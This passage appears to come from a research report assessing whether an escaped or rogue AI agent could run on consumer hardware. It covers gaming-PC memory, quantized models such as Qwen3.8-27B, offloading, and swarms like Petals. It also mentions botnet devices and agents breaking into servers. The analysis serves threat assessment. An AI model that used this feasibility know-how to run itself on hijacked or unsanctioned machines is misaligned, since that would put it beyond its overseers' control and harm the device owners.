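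| Model | Graphics memory needed | Machines with that much | Main memory needed | Machines with that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 8 GB | 75–78% | 14 GB | at least 79% |
| 14 billion | 11.5 GB | 40–49% | 17.5 GB | at least 37% |
| 30 billion | 20.5 GB | 2–10% | 26.5 GB | at least 37% |
| 70 billion | 42 GB | under 5% | 48 GB | under 22% |
| 120 billion | 67 GB | under 5% | 73 GB | under 22% |

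In the first three rows, the lower figure for graphics memory is the sum of the November shares for whichever of 8, 12, 16 and 24 GB are enough for the model. It is a minimum, since a few machines have other suitable sizes. The higher figure uses the July survey, in which 36% of machines had 16 GB or more and 47% had 8 GB or less, according to TechRadar (2026). The 5% upper limit in the last two rows is that 36% minus the shares for 16 and 24 GB. The 22% upper limit for main memory is just as crude, because it counts every machine that has neither 16 nor 32 GB, including those with only 8. The true shares for the two largest models are probably far lower, and lower for 120 billion weights than for 70 billion.

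The share of machines that can hold a model drops most between 14 and 30 billion weights. At least two machines in five have a graphics card that can hold the smaller model, but perhaps one in forty can hold the larger one. A 16 GB card is slightly too small for the larger model because the weights alone take 15 GB, which leaves too little memory for the text the agent has to process.

A model that doesn't fit in graphics memory can run from main memory instead, but more slowly. An ordinary model with 30 billion weights reads 15 GB for every token, so memory that delivers 77 GB/s limits it to 5 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses only 3 billion weights per token reads 1.5 GB, which raises the limit to about 50. Such a model could run at a useful speed on a PC with 32 GB of main memory and a modest graphics card, or none. This design can therefore make a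 model of this size practical on more than a third of gaming PCs instead of 2%.

The length of the text matters about as much. At the 68,000 tokens typical of a long session, an 8-billion-weight model needs about 9 GB of cache. With the weights and the owner's 2 GB, the total is 15 GB, and the share of machines with enough graphics memory falls from at least 75% to between 19% and 36%. An operator can save memory by shortening the text, which removes part of the agent's record of its work, or by storing the cache with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. Even the first row of the table leaves little spare memory, because real 4-bit files are slightly larger than the formula gives.

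All of this assumes the owner isn't playing a game. According to tbreak, modern games can use 10 to 16 GB of graphics memory at high settings, and they stutter when they need more than the card has. An agent would have to unload its model during a game and reload the weights afterwards, or it would make the game stutter.

If the November shares applied to the 38 million people online on Steam at its peak, about 15 million of their machines would have 12, 16 or 24 GB of graphics memory, including nearly 900,000 with 24 GB. These are loose estimates, because survey respondents may differ from the people online at a given moment. The total could well be higher, because Steam has more users than are ever online at once.

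### Phones, television boxes and appliances

Recent phones mostly have between 4 and 16 GB of memory, shared with the operating system and the owner's apps. The 8-billion-weight model and its cache would take 6 GB, so only phones with more memory might be able to run it. Cheap Android television boxes typically have 1 to 4 GB, and home routers usually have well under 1 GB.

A model with one billion weights takes 0.5 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a box with 2 GB of memory but leaves little memory for text. Anything much larger has to run across several boxes, as in Anthropic's test with fifteen. If each box had 1 GB free, the 8-billion-weight model would need at least six. Routers have too little memory to contribute much even in a group, so they would probably pass queries to a stronger machine.

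### Home connections

Many home connections send data much more slowly than they receive it, and machines that share a model have to send data. Upload speeds often match download speeds on fiber lines, but usually not on cable. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission raised its definition of broadband to 100 Mbit/s for downloads and 20 Mbit/s for uploads. This is a policy threshold, not a measure of average household speeds, but the upload figure matches the low end of the 20 to 500 Mbit/s that Chen and colleagues assume for home connections.

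The uplink also determines how fast a model can spread from one home to another. At 20 Mbit/s, an 8-billion-weight model (4 GB) takes 27 minutes to send and a 70-billion-weight model (35 GB) takes almost four hours. Downloading the same files from a server at 100 Mbit/s takes 5 minutes for the smaller model and 47 minutes for the larger one. Disk space is rarely an obstacle, as nearly half of the surveyed PCs have more than 1 TB of storage and the most common amount of free space is between 100 and 249 GB.

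Delay is harder to judge from published tests, because most of them measure the path from a home to a nearby test server. A message between two homes in a swarm crosses two access lines and sometimes a relay. Light in a fiber covers 1,000 km in about 5 ms, one-tenth of the 50 ms per hop that the seven-PC example assumes. The rest of the delay depends on Wi-Fi, access lines and routing, and can vary widely even between two homes in the same city.

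### What a hardware survey cannot show

The survey counts a 24 GB card in full even if its owner plays games every evening and switches the PC off at night, which leaves very little time for an agent. The peak of 38 million is, if anything, a count of machines in use. Estimating how long machines stay on requires availability records.

Whether a PC can be reached from the internet depends mostly on the home router and the internet provider. The survey covers neither, so readers can't tell from it how many PCs would need a relay.

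Hardware surveys show even less about security. According to Windows Central, 20.28% of the surveyed machines ran Windows 10 in November 2026, and extended support for it ends in October 2027. That share is at best a rough sign of how many PCs may soon stop receiving fixes. It doesn't show which PCs have the current fixes installed, which have weak passwords, or which have owners who will run a program from a stranger.

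There is also no reason to expect hijacked machines to resemble those in the survey. Most of Kimwolf's two million devices were television boxes, which have far less memory than a gaming PC. Applying the share of PCs that can hold a 14-billion-weight model, 40%, to Kimwolf would give 800,000 capable machines, but the real number might be close to zero.

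## Benchmarks on a single machine

Splitting a model across home connections makes it slow, so the alternative is a good model that fits on one machine. The best-tested candidate in late 2026 is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August. At 16 bits per weight it needs about 56 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, lists requirements of 31 GB at 8 bits, 17 to 19 GB at 4 bits, 13 to 16 GB at 3 bits and 11 to 13 GB at 2 bits. Most gaming PCs could therefore use this model only if it still works as an agent at 4 bits per weight or fewer.

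### Rounding the weights

Most quantization formats divide the weights into small groups, often of 32, and store one step size for each group. Each weight is rounded to a whole number of steps, which with 4 bits can take 16 values, for example from −8 to 7. If the step is 0.01, a weight of 0.0237 is stored as 2, and the processor reads it as 0.02. The step size takes 16 bits, or half a bit for each of the 32 weights, which is why many "4-bit" files use about 4.5 bits per weight. Small groups help because a single large weight makes the step coarser for every other weight in its group.

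Each bit removed from a weight doubles the step between the values it can take and roughly quadruples the average squared error. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, measured about the same factor for trellis coding, a more elaborate method that chooses the values for a run of weights together. At 2 bits, trellis coding is within about 10% of the smallest error theoretically possible for weights with a bell-shaped distribution, so better rounding could reduce the error only slightly.

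Newer methods gain more by giving extra bits to the parts of a model where errors do the most damage. To find those parts, the software runs sample text through the model. Many methods use short passages from the web as the sample text. Kim instead used sessions in which the full model worked as a coding agent, and counted errors only in the tokens the model wrote, not in the long tool results it read.

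### What agents lose at 4 bits and below

Agents running on 4-bit models keep most of their accuracy but may work differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four older coding models three times on each of 115 programming-contest problems, letting them test their code up to five times per problem. Two common 4-bit methods caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the models. But the models solved so few problems that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The best model, with 32 billion weights, solved 13.9% at 16 bits and about 11% at 4 bits.

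The change in behavior was clearer. At 16 bits, the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, solved problems 17 times without testing its code and 10 times with testing. After quantization with one of the 4-bit methods, those numbers were 0 and 25. Testing uses tokens, so a quantized agent may be slower than you would expect from its tokens per second, even if it is just as accurate.

DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software engineering tasks, is a harder test because its tasks are longer. Each takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average, with a median text of 92,000 tokens. According to Kim, Nvidia's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B solves at least as many of these tasks as the 16-bit original. Below 4 bits, the results vary widely between compression methods. The table shows how many tasks each compressed file solved relative to the 16-bit model in the same test setup. Kim tested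 the NariQ files, and Unsloth published the results for the others.

| Bits per weight | Compressed file | Tasks solved, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4.16 | Unsloth | 90% |
| 3.80 | Unsloth | 93% |
| 3.00 | GSQ-RCO | 63% |
| 3.00 | NariQ | 107% |
| 2.85 | Unsloth | 72% |
| 2.50 | Unsloth | 54% |
| 2.50 | NariQ | 105% |
| 2.27 | Unsloth | 32% |
| 2.00 | NariQ | 75% |

Most of this damage doesn't show up in short tests. The GSQ-RCO file scored 96.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. Small errors that add up over a long task could explain the difference. If each tool call had an extra chance of about 0.3% of ruining the task, 63% of otherwise successful tasks would still succeed after 150 calls, while a test with a single call would show almost no change. This is only a rough illustration, because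 real agents can recover from some mistakes.

Short tests are also noisy. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), two nearly identical 5-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.7% and 78.5% on school mathematics, each with an error of about 1.2 points. The higher-scoring version did slightly worse on a test of general knowledge.

The NariQ results suggest that 2.5 bits can be enough for long agent tasks, a finding that would matter a great deal if it holds up. But Kim both made and tested the files, using one model and one attempt per DeepSWE task. The 16-bit model solved 44 tasks and the 3-bit file solved 47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison with other methods is weaker still, because Unsloth used a different agent program and at least three attempts per task. Even NariQ does much worse at 2 bits, where it solved 33 tasks and its mathematics score fell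 to 86%.

None of the agent experiments included an 8-bit version, but there is little reason to expect a problem. Each extra bit cuts the squared rounding error by a factor of four, so 8-bit rounding has about 256 times less error than 4-bit rounding, which already does well. The drawback of an 8-bit version on consumer machines is its size.

### Leaving room for the text

Qwen3.8-27B has an unusually small key-value cache. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, lists 64 layers, of which only 16 store keys and values for every token. The other 48 keep a summary whose size doesn't grow with the text. Each of the 16 layers has 4 key-value heads with 256 values, so at two bytes per value the cache takes

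2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

This is one-fifth of what the Llama-2-70B layout needs. The next table shows how much text would fit beside the compressed weights with 2 GB reserved for the owner's desktop and browser. The software also needs some working memory, so the real limits are a little lower.

| Graphics card | Bits per weight | Size of weights | Room for text |
|---|---|---|---|
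| 8 GB | 2.0 | 6.8 GB | none |
| 12 GB | 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 49,000 tokens |
| 12 GB | 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 24,000 tokens |
| 16 GB | 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 85,000 tokens |
| 16 GB | 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 60,000 tokens |
| 24 GB | 4.2 | 14.0 GB | 122,000 tokens |

Only the 24 GB card has room for the 92,000 tokens of a typical DeepSWE task. Storing the cache in 8 bits would double the room and let 16 GB cards, which at least 19% of surveyed gaming PCs have, handle such tasks. Unsloth already offers an 8-bit cache with one of its 4-bit files, and Kim plans something similar for NariQ. Until somebody tests the combination, it isn't safe to assume that a 16 GB card can match the published scores. Kim's agents could use up to 262,144 tokens, and an agent that has to keep discarding its history may solve fewer tasks.

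Speed is less of a problem. On an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with roughly 1,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the 3-bit NariQ file ran at 89 tokens a second with 4,000 tokens of context and 71 with 64,000. Gaming cards with 16 GB of memory typically have a quarter to half that bandwidth. If speed scales with bandwidth, they would generate about 20 to 45 tokens a second and take about 40 to 90 minutes to reach the yardstick of 100,000 tokens. However, Kim's software is tuned for one recent generation of Nvidia cards, and with cards older than the 2020 generation it runs on the main processor instead.

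### Mixture of experts on limited memory

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, and the selection can change from one token to the next. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token, as *Dynamic HBM Repartitioning for Multi-Turn MoE Serving* (2026) describes.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, of which it uses about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes 17.5 GB of memory but reads only 1.5 GB per token. A conventional dense model with 27 billion weights takes 13.5 GB and reads all of it for each token. With the 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth assumed for the seven PCs, the mixture-of-experts model can generate at most 200 tokens a second and the dense model at most 22. The mixture-of-experts model therefore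 needs 30% more memory, but its maximum speed is nine times higher.

Measured gains are smaller. On commercial servers, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an earlier model of the same size, runs at 170 tokens a second and Qwen3.8-27B runs at 48, according to *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The first is about 3.5 times as fast, although servers handle many requests at once and providers use different hardware.

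*Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) tested much smaller models on an Apple M2 and on a Jetson, a small Nvidia board. OLMoE was 10% slower than the dense Llama-3.2-1B on the M2 and 31% slower on the Jetson, which has slower memory. The two models should run at about the same speed, because OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights per token. OLMoE generated 114.5 tokens a second on the M2, nearly twice as many as the dense Gemma-2-2B, though its file is about two and a half times as large.

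The faster model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is somewhat less capable. Qwen reports that it scored 51.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, while the dense Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3%. An owner of a 24 GB card would probably prefer the dense model for difficult work, but the mixture-of-experts model remains the practical choice for a PC that has to run the model from main memory.

### Offloading to main memory and disk

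Offloading is slow because decode uses each weight only once per token, so the graphics card spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from main memory. *MoBiLE* (2025) explains that this is worse on consumer cards because their memory is often only slightly larger than the weights a mixture-of-experts model uses per token. This leaves little space to keep recently used experts in case the router picks them again.

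Mixtral-8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, shows how much the link's speed matters. At 16 bits, its experts take up 84 GB of its 87 GB, according to *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Inference by Hiding Offloading Latency with Speculative Decoding* (2025). The model uses two of the eight experts in each layer, so a card that holds none of them has to fetch 21 GB for every token, which takes 0.67 seconds at 31.5 GB/s.

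*Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025) measured 2.37 tokens a second for such a system, presumably with a faster link, and 0.79 for the larger Mixtral-8x22B. Storing the smaller model's experts in 3 bits raised its speed to 12.3 tokens a second, and 2 bits raised it to 18.1. These gains of 5.2 and 7.6 times are close to the reduction in data from 16 bits to 3 and 2, as expected if the link limits the speed. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 2.3 hours at 3 bits and 1.5 hours at 2 bits, down from almost 12 hours.

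Another approach is to leave the experts in main memory and run them on the main processor. Memory that delivers 77 GB/s to the processor is more than twice as fast as a 31.5 GB/s link to the card, and only the small results have to cross the link. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) finds that it works best to copy some experts to the card and run the rest on the main processor. Copying the busiest experts reduces the main processor's load, but copying too many makes the card the bottleneck. The busiest experts matter most when the machine processes many tokens together, as in prefill.

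Reading weights from disk lets a machine run models larger than its memory, but far more slowly. Alibaba's largest open model in the same family has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion of them per token. Unsloth has compressed it to 397 GB, a little more than 1 bit per weight. If each token requires the same fraction of the file as it does of the weights, the machine reads about 16 GB per token. A fast consumer solid-state drive delivers around 7 GB/s, so each token would take 2.2 seconds and the yardstick would take 62 hours. Keeping 120 GB of the file in memory would reduce this to about 44 hours.

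This is calculated rather than measured. The compressed model's file would need more free disk space than most gaming PCs have, and the model may not be worth the wait. Another large model, compressed to Unsloth's smallest format, matched the original's most likely next token only 66% of the time.

Reading model weights from disk also uses a lot of energy. *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, would use 4.7 to 9.8 times as much energy per token with its experts stored on a solid-state drive as with the whole model in the graphics processor's memory. The study finds the delays manageable, but it assumes a data-center link that no home PC has.

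### Unified memory: fast reading or fast writing

Computers with unified memory avoid the slow link, but different machines do well at different phases of inference. Nvidia's DGX Spark has about four times the computing power of Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip, while the Mac has about three times the memory bandwidth.

Clark's *Import AI 432* describes a 2025 test by Exo Labs, whose software can join the two machines so that each does the phase it is better at. The test used Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, with 8,192 input tokens and 32 output tokens. Together, the machines took 1.47 seconds for prefill and 0.85 for decode, which was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. These figures give approximate speeds for each machine. The last two rows apply those speeds to the average coding session in Zhu and colleagues' logs, where only 550,000 of the 12.9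 million input tokens need prefill if the cache is kept.

| | DGX Spark | Mac Studio M3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens a second | 5,600 | 1,450 |
| Decode, tokens a second | 11 | 38 |
| Average coding session with the cache intact | 69 minutes | 26 minutes |
| The same session without any cache | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours |

The Mac is much faster as long as it keeps the cache, because it then spends most of its time writing output. If the agent keeps losing its cache, for instance because the owner needs the memory, the Spark is faster. Both machines would slow down as the text grew beyond the 8,192 tokens tested. Exo Labs has an interest in showing that the machines complement each other, but the derived speeds fit the hardware specifications well.

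At 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B takes 14 GB, slightly less than the tested model's 16 GB, so decode should run at similar speeds, around 12 tokens a second on the Spark and 40 on the Mac. Prefill would be more than three times slower, because its speed depends on the number of weights, not their size in memory.

AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips have a memory bandwidth of about 256 GB/s, close to the Spark's 273 GB/s. Their decode ceiling is therefore about the same, but their prefill speed can't be inferred from bandwidth.

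### The best models for each size of memory

With 24 GB of memory, the strongest choice is probably Qwen3.8-27B quantized to 4 bits. Qwen reports that the model scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro (a set of software engineering tasks) and 42.2% on DeepSWE. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, scored only 13.3% on DeepSWE. Muse Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model of similar size from Meta, scored 51.7% on Terminal-Bench and 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro.

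Other testers' results were close to Qwen's on DeepSWE but well below them on Terminal-Bench. On DeepSWE, Kim counted 44 solved tasks (39%) and Unsloth an average of 45.7 (40%). On Terminal-Bench, Kim measured 62.6% and Unsloth 59.2%, compared with Qwen's 73.0%. The gap shows that a model's score depends heavily on the agent program it runs in. It doesn't prove that Qwen's figure is wrong, because the agent programs differed and both testers used a subset of 82 tasks.

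With 16 GB, the same model at 2.5 or 3 bits looks best if the NariQ results hold and the text stays short enough. The model still fits in 12 GB, but the owner has to choose between a weaker 2-bit version and room for very little text.

An 8 GB card needs a smaller model, usually one with around 8 billion weights. Models of this size have improved quickly on exam questions. In Epoch AI's data, which end in August 2025, Llama 3.1-8B scored 26% in July 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Less than a year later, a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 scored 61%. But answering a question is much easier for a small model than keeping track of 150 tool calls, so these scores are weak evidence of how well small models work as agents.

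Having 128 GB helps less than one might expect. A commenter on anana_'s forum post, *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, said the 27-billion-weight model had beaten every open model with 40 to 150 billion weights on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks. A forum comment is weak evidence, but Alibaba Cloud similarly claims that even Qwen3.6-27B outperformed the company's older 397-billion-weight model on every major coding benchmark.

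The extra memory is still useful for running the 27-billion-weight model at 8 or 16 bits, giving it a longer text, or running several agents at once. It could also hold a model with more than 150 billion weights at 4 bits or fewer, though the best open models are much larger.

Qwen3.8-27B gets its results partly by generating many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens a second, or about 110,000 tokens, slightly more than the yardstick. At the speeds estimated above, one such task would take about 45 minutes on the Mac Studio and two and a half hours on the Spark, not counting prefill or tools. Turning off the model's reasoning cuts the output to about 45,000 tokens but also lowers its score from 20 to 10.

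### How far they trail the frontier

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has changed so much that its scores are hard to compare over time. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August 2026, one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). By late November, it scored 20 on a revised version with harder tests. The score fell because the tests changed, not because the model became worse, though the newer tests may show weaknesses that the older ones missed.

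Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the index then in use in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

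More recent figures suggest that the lag hasn't grown much. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that Qwen3.5-27B, even with its own reasoning turned off, matched the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year before. Qwen's August table compares Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released six months earlier. Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 78.2% for Opus 4.6, and 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4%.

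The SWE-bench Pro comparison overstates Qwen's performance relative to Opus, because the Qwen team corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model but used Anthropic's published score for Opus. If Qwen's Terminal-Bench score also depends on the agent program as much as the independent tests suggest, an estimate of six months is probably too short. The older estimate of 6 to 12 months still seems reasonable, with the upper half of that range more likely for long agent tasks.

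Open-weight models trail the frontier by less when their size isn't limited. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put their average lag at three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average since January 2026 at four months. These figures don't apply to consumer machines. A model with 753 billion weights needs about 377 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, about three times what a 128 GB computer has. The shorter lag is relevant to an agent that can rent or break into a server, while an agent on a gaming PC is limited to smaller models.

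The lag is longer for breaking into computers, even with large open models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in its index of cyber capabilities, trailed closed models by six to seven months. Any open model small enough to run on a gaming card must trail by at least as much on that index.

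## Benchmarks of one model split across machines

A single gaming card can run a model of at most about 30 billion weights. Several systems run larger models by splitting them across machines, with published speeds ranging from a third of a token per second to more than thirty. Most of this variation comes from the network. Some testers connected computers on one desk with short cables. Others used the internet, where messages take hundreds of times longer, and an agent on scattered home machines would have to do the same.

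### How Petals builds a chain

Petals, the volunteer system that Borzunov and colleagues built, has servers and clients. A server has a graphics card and holds some consecutive layers of the model. A client is a program that requests text from the model, and it needs no graphics card. One computer can be both a server and a client.

1. The client looks up which servers hold which layers. The directory is a distributed hash table, which the participants store in pieces among themselves, so no central machine has to keep it.
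2. The client sends short test messages to nearby servers to measure the delay. It then picks the chain that covers every layer in the least time, adding up each server's computing time and the delay to reach it.
3. Using a small part of the model that it stores itself, the client turns the text into lists of numbers and sends them to the first server.
4. Each server runs its layers, adds to its own key-value cache, and sends the result to the next server. It also sends the client a copy, so that a replacement can rebuild the cache if a server disappears.
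5. The client receives the last server's result, calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary and picks the next token. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

The client calculates the scores, so the last server sends back only a few kilobytes instead of the half-megabyte message that slowed Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's relay test. But a client for BLOOM needs 12 GB of main memory, mostly to hold its part of the model. Users also have to trust strangers' servers with their text.

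Servers choose their layers without a coordinator. Each one posts its layers and its measured speed in the directory. A new server loads the consecutive layers that the swarm currently processes most slowly. All servers check the directory again from time to time and switch layers if that would make the whole swarm much faster. If every server holding certain layers leaves, other servers load those layers.

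The stated minimum for a Petals server is 16 GB of main memory, a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and a 100 Mbit/s connection, which is five times the upload speed in the US definition of broadband. At 16 bits per weight, BLOOM would need 44 such servers. Petals stores each weight in 8 bits, which cuts the number of servers to 22 and the network delay by half.

### Petals' speeds in 2022 and 2023

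Borzunov and colleagues' tests with three A100 data-center cards show most clearly how much separating the machines slows a model. BLOOM generated 2.46 tokens a second with all three cards in one server, and 1.71 with the cards in three separate servers joined by a fast link with almost no delay. At 100 Mbit/s with a 100 ms round trip, the rate fell to 1.23, half the single-server speed. Llama 2 70B on three T4 cards generated 1.57 tokens a second under the same network conditions.

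Network delay slowed longer chains more. To imitate weaker hardware, the researchers divided A100 cards into twelve virtual servers. Raising the round-trip time from under 5 ms to 100 ms cut the speed from 1.24 tokens a second to 0.57, so each token took 0.95 seconds longer. Thirteen one-way hops of 50 ms account for only 0.65 seconds of that. If the seven PCs in the earlier example lost as much time per hop, they would generate 1.6 tokens a second instead of 2.1.

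Bandwidth mattered much less for a single user. Reducing the link speed from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s did not change Llama 2's speed on short texts and slowed BLOOM by 3% on the three A100s.

A swarm spends most of its time waiting, so it can serve several users without slowing each one much. When eight clients used the twelve virtual servers at once, each ran about 20% slower, and together they got more than six times as much text as one client alone. Ten users on ten RTX 3090 gaming cards fared worse, each getting 0.34 tokens a second over 100 Mbit/s connections with 100 ms of latency.

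The test on real scattered machines used fourteen servers in Europe and North America, owned by individuals and university laboratories. They had connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s and GPUs ranging from the RTX 2080 Ti to the A5000. Four were behind firewalls and needed a relay. BLOOM generated 0.83 tokens a second, or 0.79 with a text of 2,048 tokens. At 0.83 tokens a second, the yardstick of 100,000 tokens takes about 34 hours.

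Prefill adds to this. The fourteen servers process a single 128-token passage at 33 tokens a second, and 64 such passages together at a combined 179 tokens a second. The average coding session prefills 550,000 tokens, which would take 4.7 hours at 33 tokens a second and 51 minutes at 179.

These results show that the method worked, but the models are outdated. Current models a fraction of BLOOM's size are much better. Also, 2,048 tokens is a small part of what an agent accumulates, so these tests don't show how Petals would perform with 68,000 tokens in every server's cache.

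### The comparison with offloading

Borzunov and colleagues say that Petals is up to ten times faster than offloading, and their measurements support this for the software of the time. Offloading Llama 2 on a T4 produced 0.14 tokens a second, and Petals was 11 times as fast with a 100 ms round trip. Petals was about 25 times as fast as offloading BLOOM on an A100.

Petals has a smaller advantage over the best offloading that hardware of the time allowed. An ideal offloading setup would generate 0.18 tokens a second with BLOOM, so the fourteen real servers were 4.6 times as fast. For Llama 2 at 4 bits, the 1.1 seconds per token calculated earlier for offloading is 0.9 tokens a second, and Petals was less than twice as fast, at 1.57. The gap was smaller still for bulk work. With 64 passages at once, the ideal single card would process 170 tokens a second, and the fourteen servers processed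 179.

Mixture-of-experts models have since further strengthened the case for offloading over a swarm, because the machine fetches fewer weights for each token. A swarm gains far less, because the network delay stays the same however few weights each server reads. Mixtral-8x7B ran at 12.3 tokens a second with 3-bit experts in main memory, well above any speed Petals achieved with a large model.

### The public swarm since 2023

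In its early years, anyone could chat with BLOOM and BLOOMZ, a version tuned to follow instructions, through a website that ran on the volunteers' servers. The 2023 paper describes a persistent swarm that also runs Llama 2.

It is unclear how much of the public Petals swarm is left in 2026. Petals has a health monitor, a web page that shows the state of the swarm. Servers also use it to check that outsiders can reach them before they go online. Recent counts of servers, models and users are hard to find. In *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*, Hakim and Hasan (2025) wanted to test a new way of choosing chains on the public swarm but gave up, reporting that they couldn't join it as a client and that it didn't accept modified code. This is odd, because Petals was designed for clients to join, and it is weak evidence about the swarm's health.

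Petals is still used as a research tool. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to study where to place layers and how to route requests. The paper proves that finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly for large swarms, and offers a fast approximation that cut inference times significantly. It also includes a simulator that runs without graphics cards. None of this provides a large pool of volunteers to run an agent, so an operator would probably have to recruit the servers first.

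### Newer systems for the internet

The strongest recent results on total output come from BloomBee, which Chen and colleagues built on top of Petals. In their most realistic test, they split LLaMA-30B, an older model with about 30 billion weights, across an A100 in California and two gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada. (The paper calls the gaming cards RTX 4090s in one place and 5090s in another.) BloomBee generated 108 tokens a second, compared with 89 for Petals and 66 for Helix, another system for mixed hardware. Each system was processing 32 short requests at once, so each request got 2.1 to 3.4 tokens a second.

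BloomBee leaves out machines that would slow the chain down, and it moves the key-value cache into main memory so that each card can hold more layers. In a test at 20 Mbit/s, moving the cache let the model run on two cards instead of three. Total output rose by 22% because the chain had one fewer hop.

BloomBee also compresses the messages between machines. Each transmitted number takes two bytes. The first byte contains the sign and rough size and often repeats, while the second looks almost random. BloomBee separates the first bytes from the second bytes before compressing them. On data from one model, this reduced the messages to 46% of their original size, compared with 69% for a standard compression program. In the main speed test, the messages shrank only from 416 to 313 KB.

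BloomBee splits each batch into smaller groups, so that a machine can work on one group while another is in transit. Together with compression, this raised output by 76% at 20 Mbit/s. A lone agent would gain almost nothing from either method, because it has no batch to split and its message is only 13 KB, which a 20 Mbit/s link carries in about 5 ms. Chen and colleagues describe limiting bandwidth in these tests but not adding delay, so the results leave out the main thing that slows a single user.

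Parallax, by Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), is designed to shorten the chains. It keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few machines per copy as possible. For each new request, it picks the fastest path through all the copies, which may combine the first layers of one copy with the last layers of another. The machines publish their speeds and delays every second or two, and the scheduling takes a few milliseconds even with 256 graphics cards.

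Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on seven gaming cards in several data centers, though their abstract says it ran on "real volunteer nodes". The delay between the cards was about 10 ms, much shorter than on most home connections. In the test with the largest difference, Parallax completed 0.40 requests a second with Qwen3-32B, against 0.11 for HexGen, an older system that divides the work in a fixed way. The paper doesn't report tokens a second for one user. Its average response times, such as 37.6 ms, are too short for a whole answer from a model this size, so the unit may be wrong.

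Both experiments used models that a single gaming card can now hold. At 4 bits, LLaMA-30B and Qwen3-32B each take about 16 GB, and an RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and about 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. One such card could therefore generate up to about 60 tokens a second for one user, nearly twenty times the rate each BloomBee user got from three cards. The experiments are useful tests of scheduling and compression, but an operator with the same cards would have had no reason to split these models.

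### Machines on one desk

Hobbyist clusters, where all the machines are next to each other, get much better figures. The best-known programs for this are llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, and Exo. In llama.cpp's RPC ("remote procedure call") mode, the main computer assigns some of the model's layers to each of the other computers and uses the network to have them run those layers. The developers label this mode experimental.

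The hardware reviewer Geerling, in *I clustered four Framework Mainboards to test huge LLMs*, tried Exo and llama.cpp in 2025 on four small AMD computers with 128 GB of unified memory each, connected by 5 Gbit/s Ethernet. Exo seemed abandoned at the time, and he gave up on it. With llama.cpp, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b generated 33 tokens a second on one computer and 24 on all four. As in any pipeline with one user, only one machine worked at a time, so the extra three only added delay, about 12 ms per token or 3 ms per machine.

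Four machines are useful when the model doesn't fit on one. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights and takes 227 GB when compressed to roughly 2 bits per weight. The cluster running it wrote 8.3 tokens a second but read input at only 27 tokens a second. At these speeds, an average coding session would need 5.7 hours to read its input and an hour and a half to write its output. llama.cpp crashed with the 4-bit version. A third program, distributed-llama, ran Llama 3.1 405B but sometimes got stuck repeating one word.

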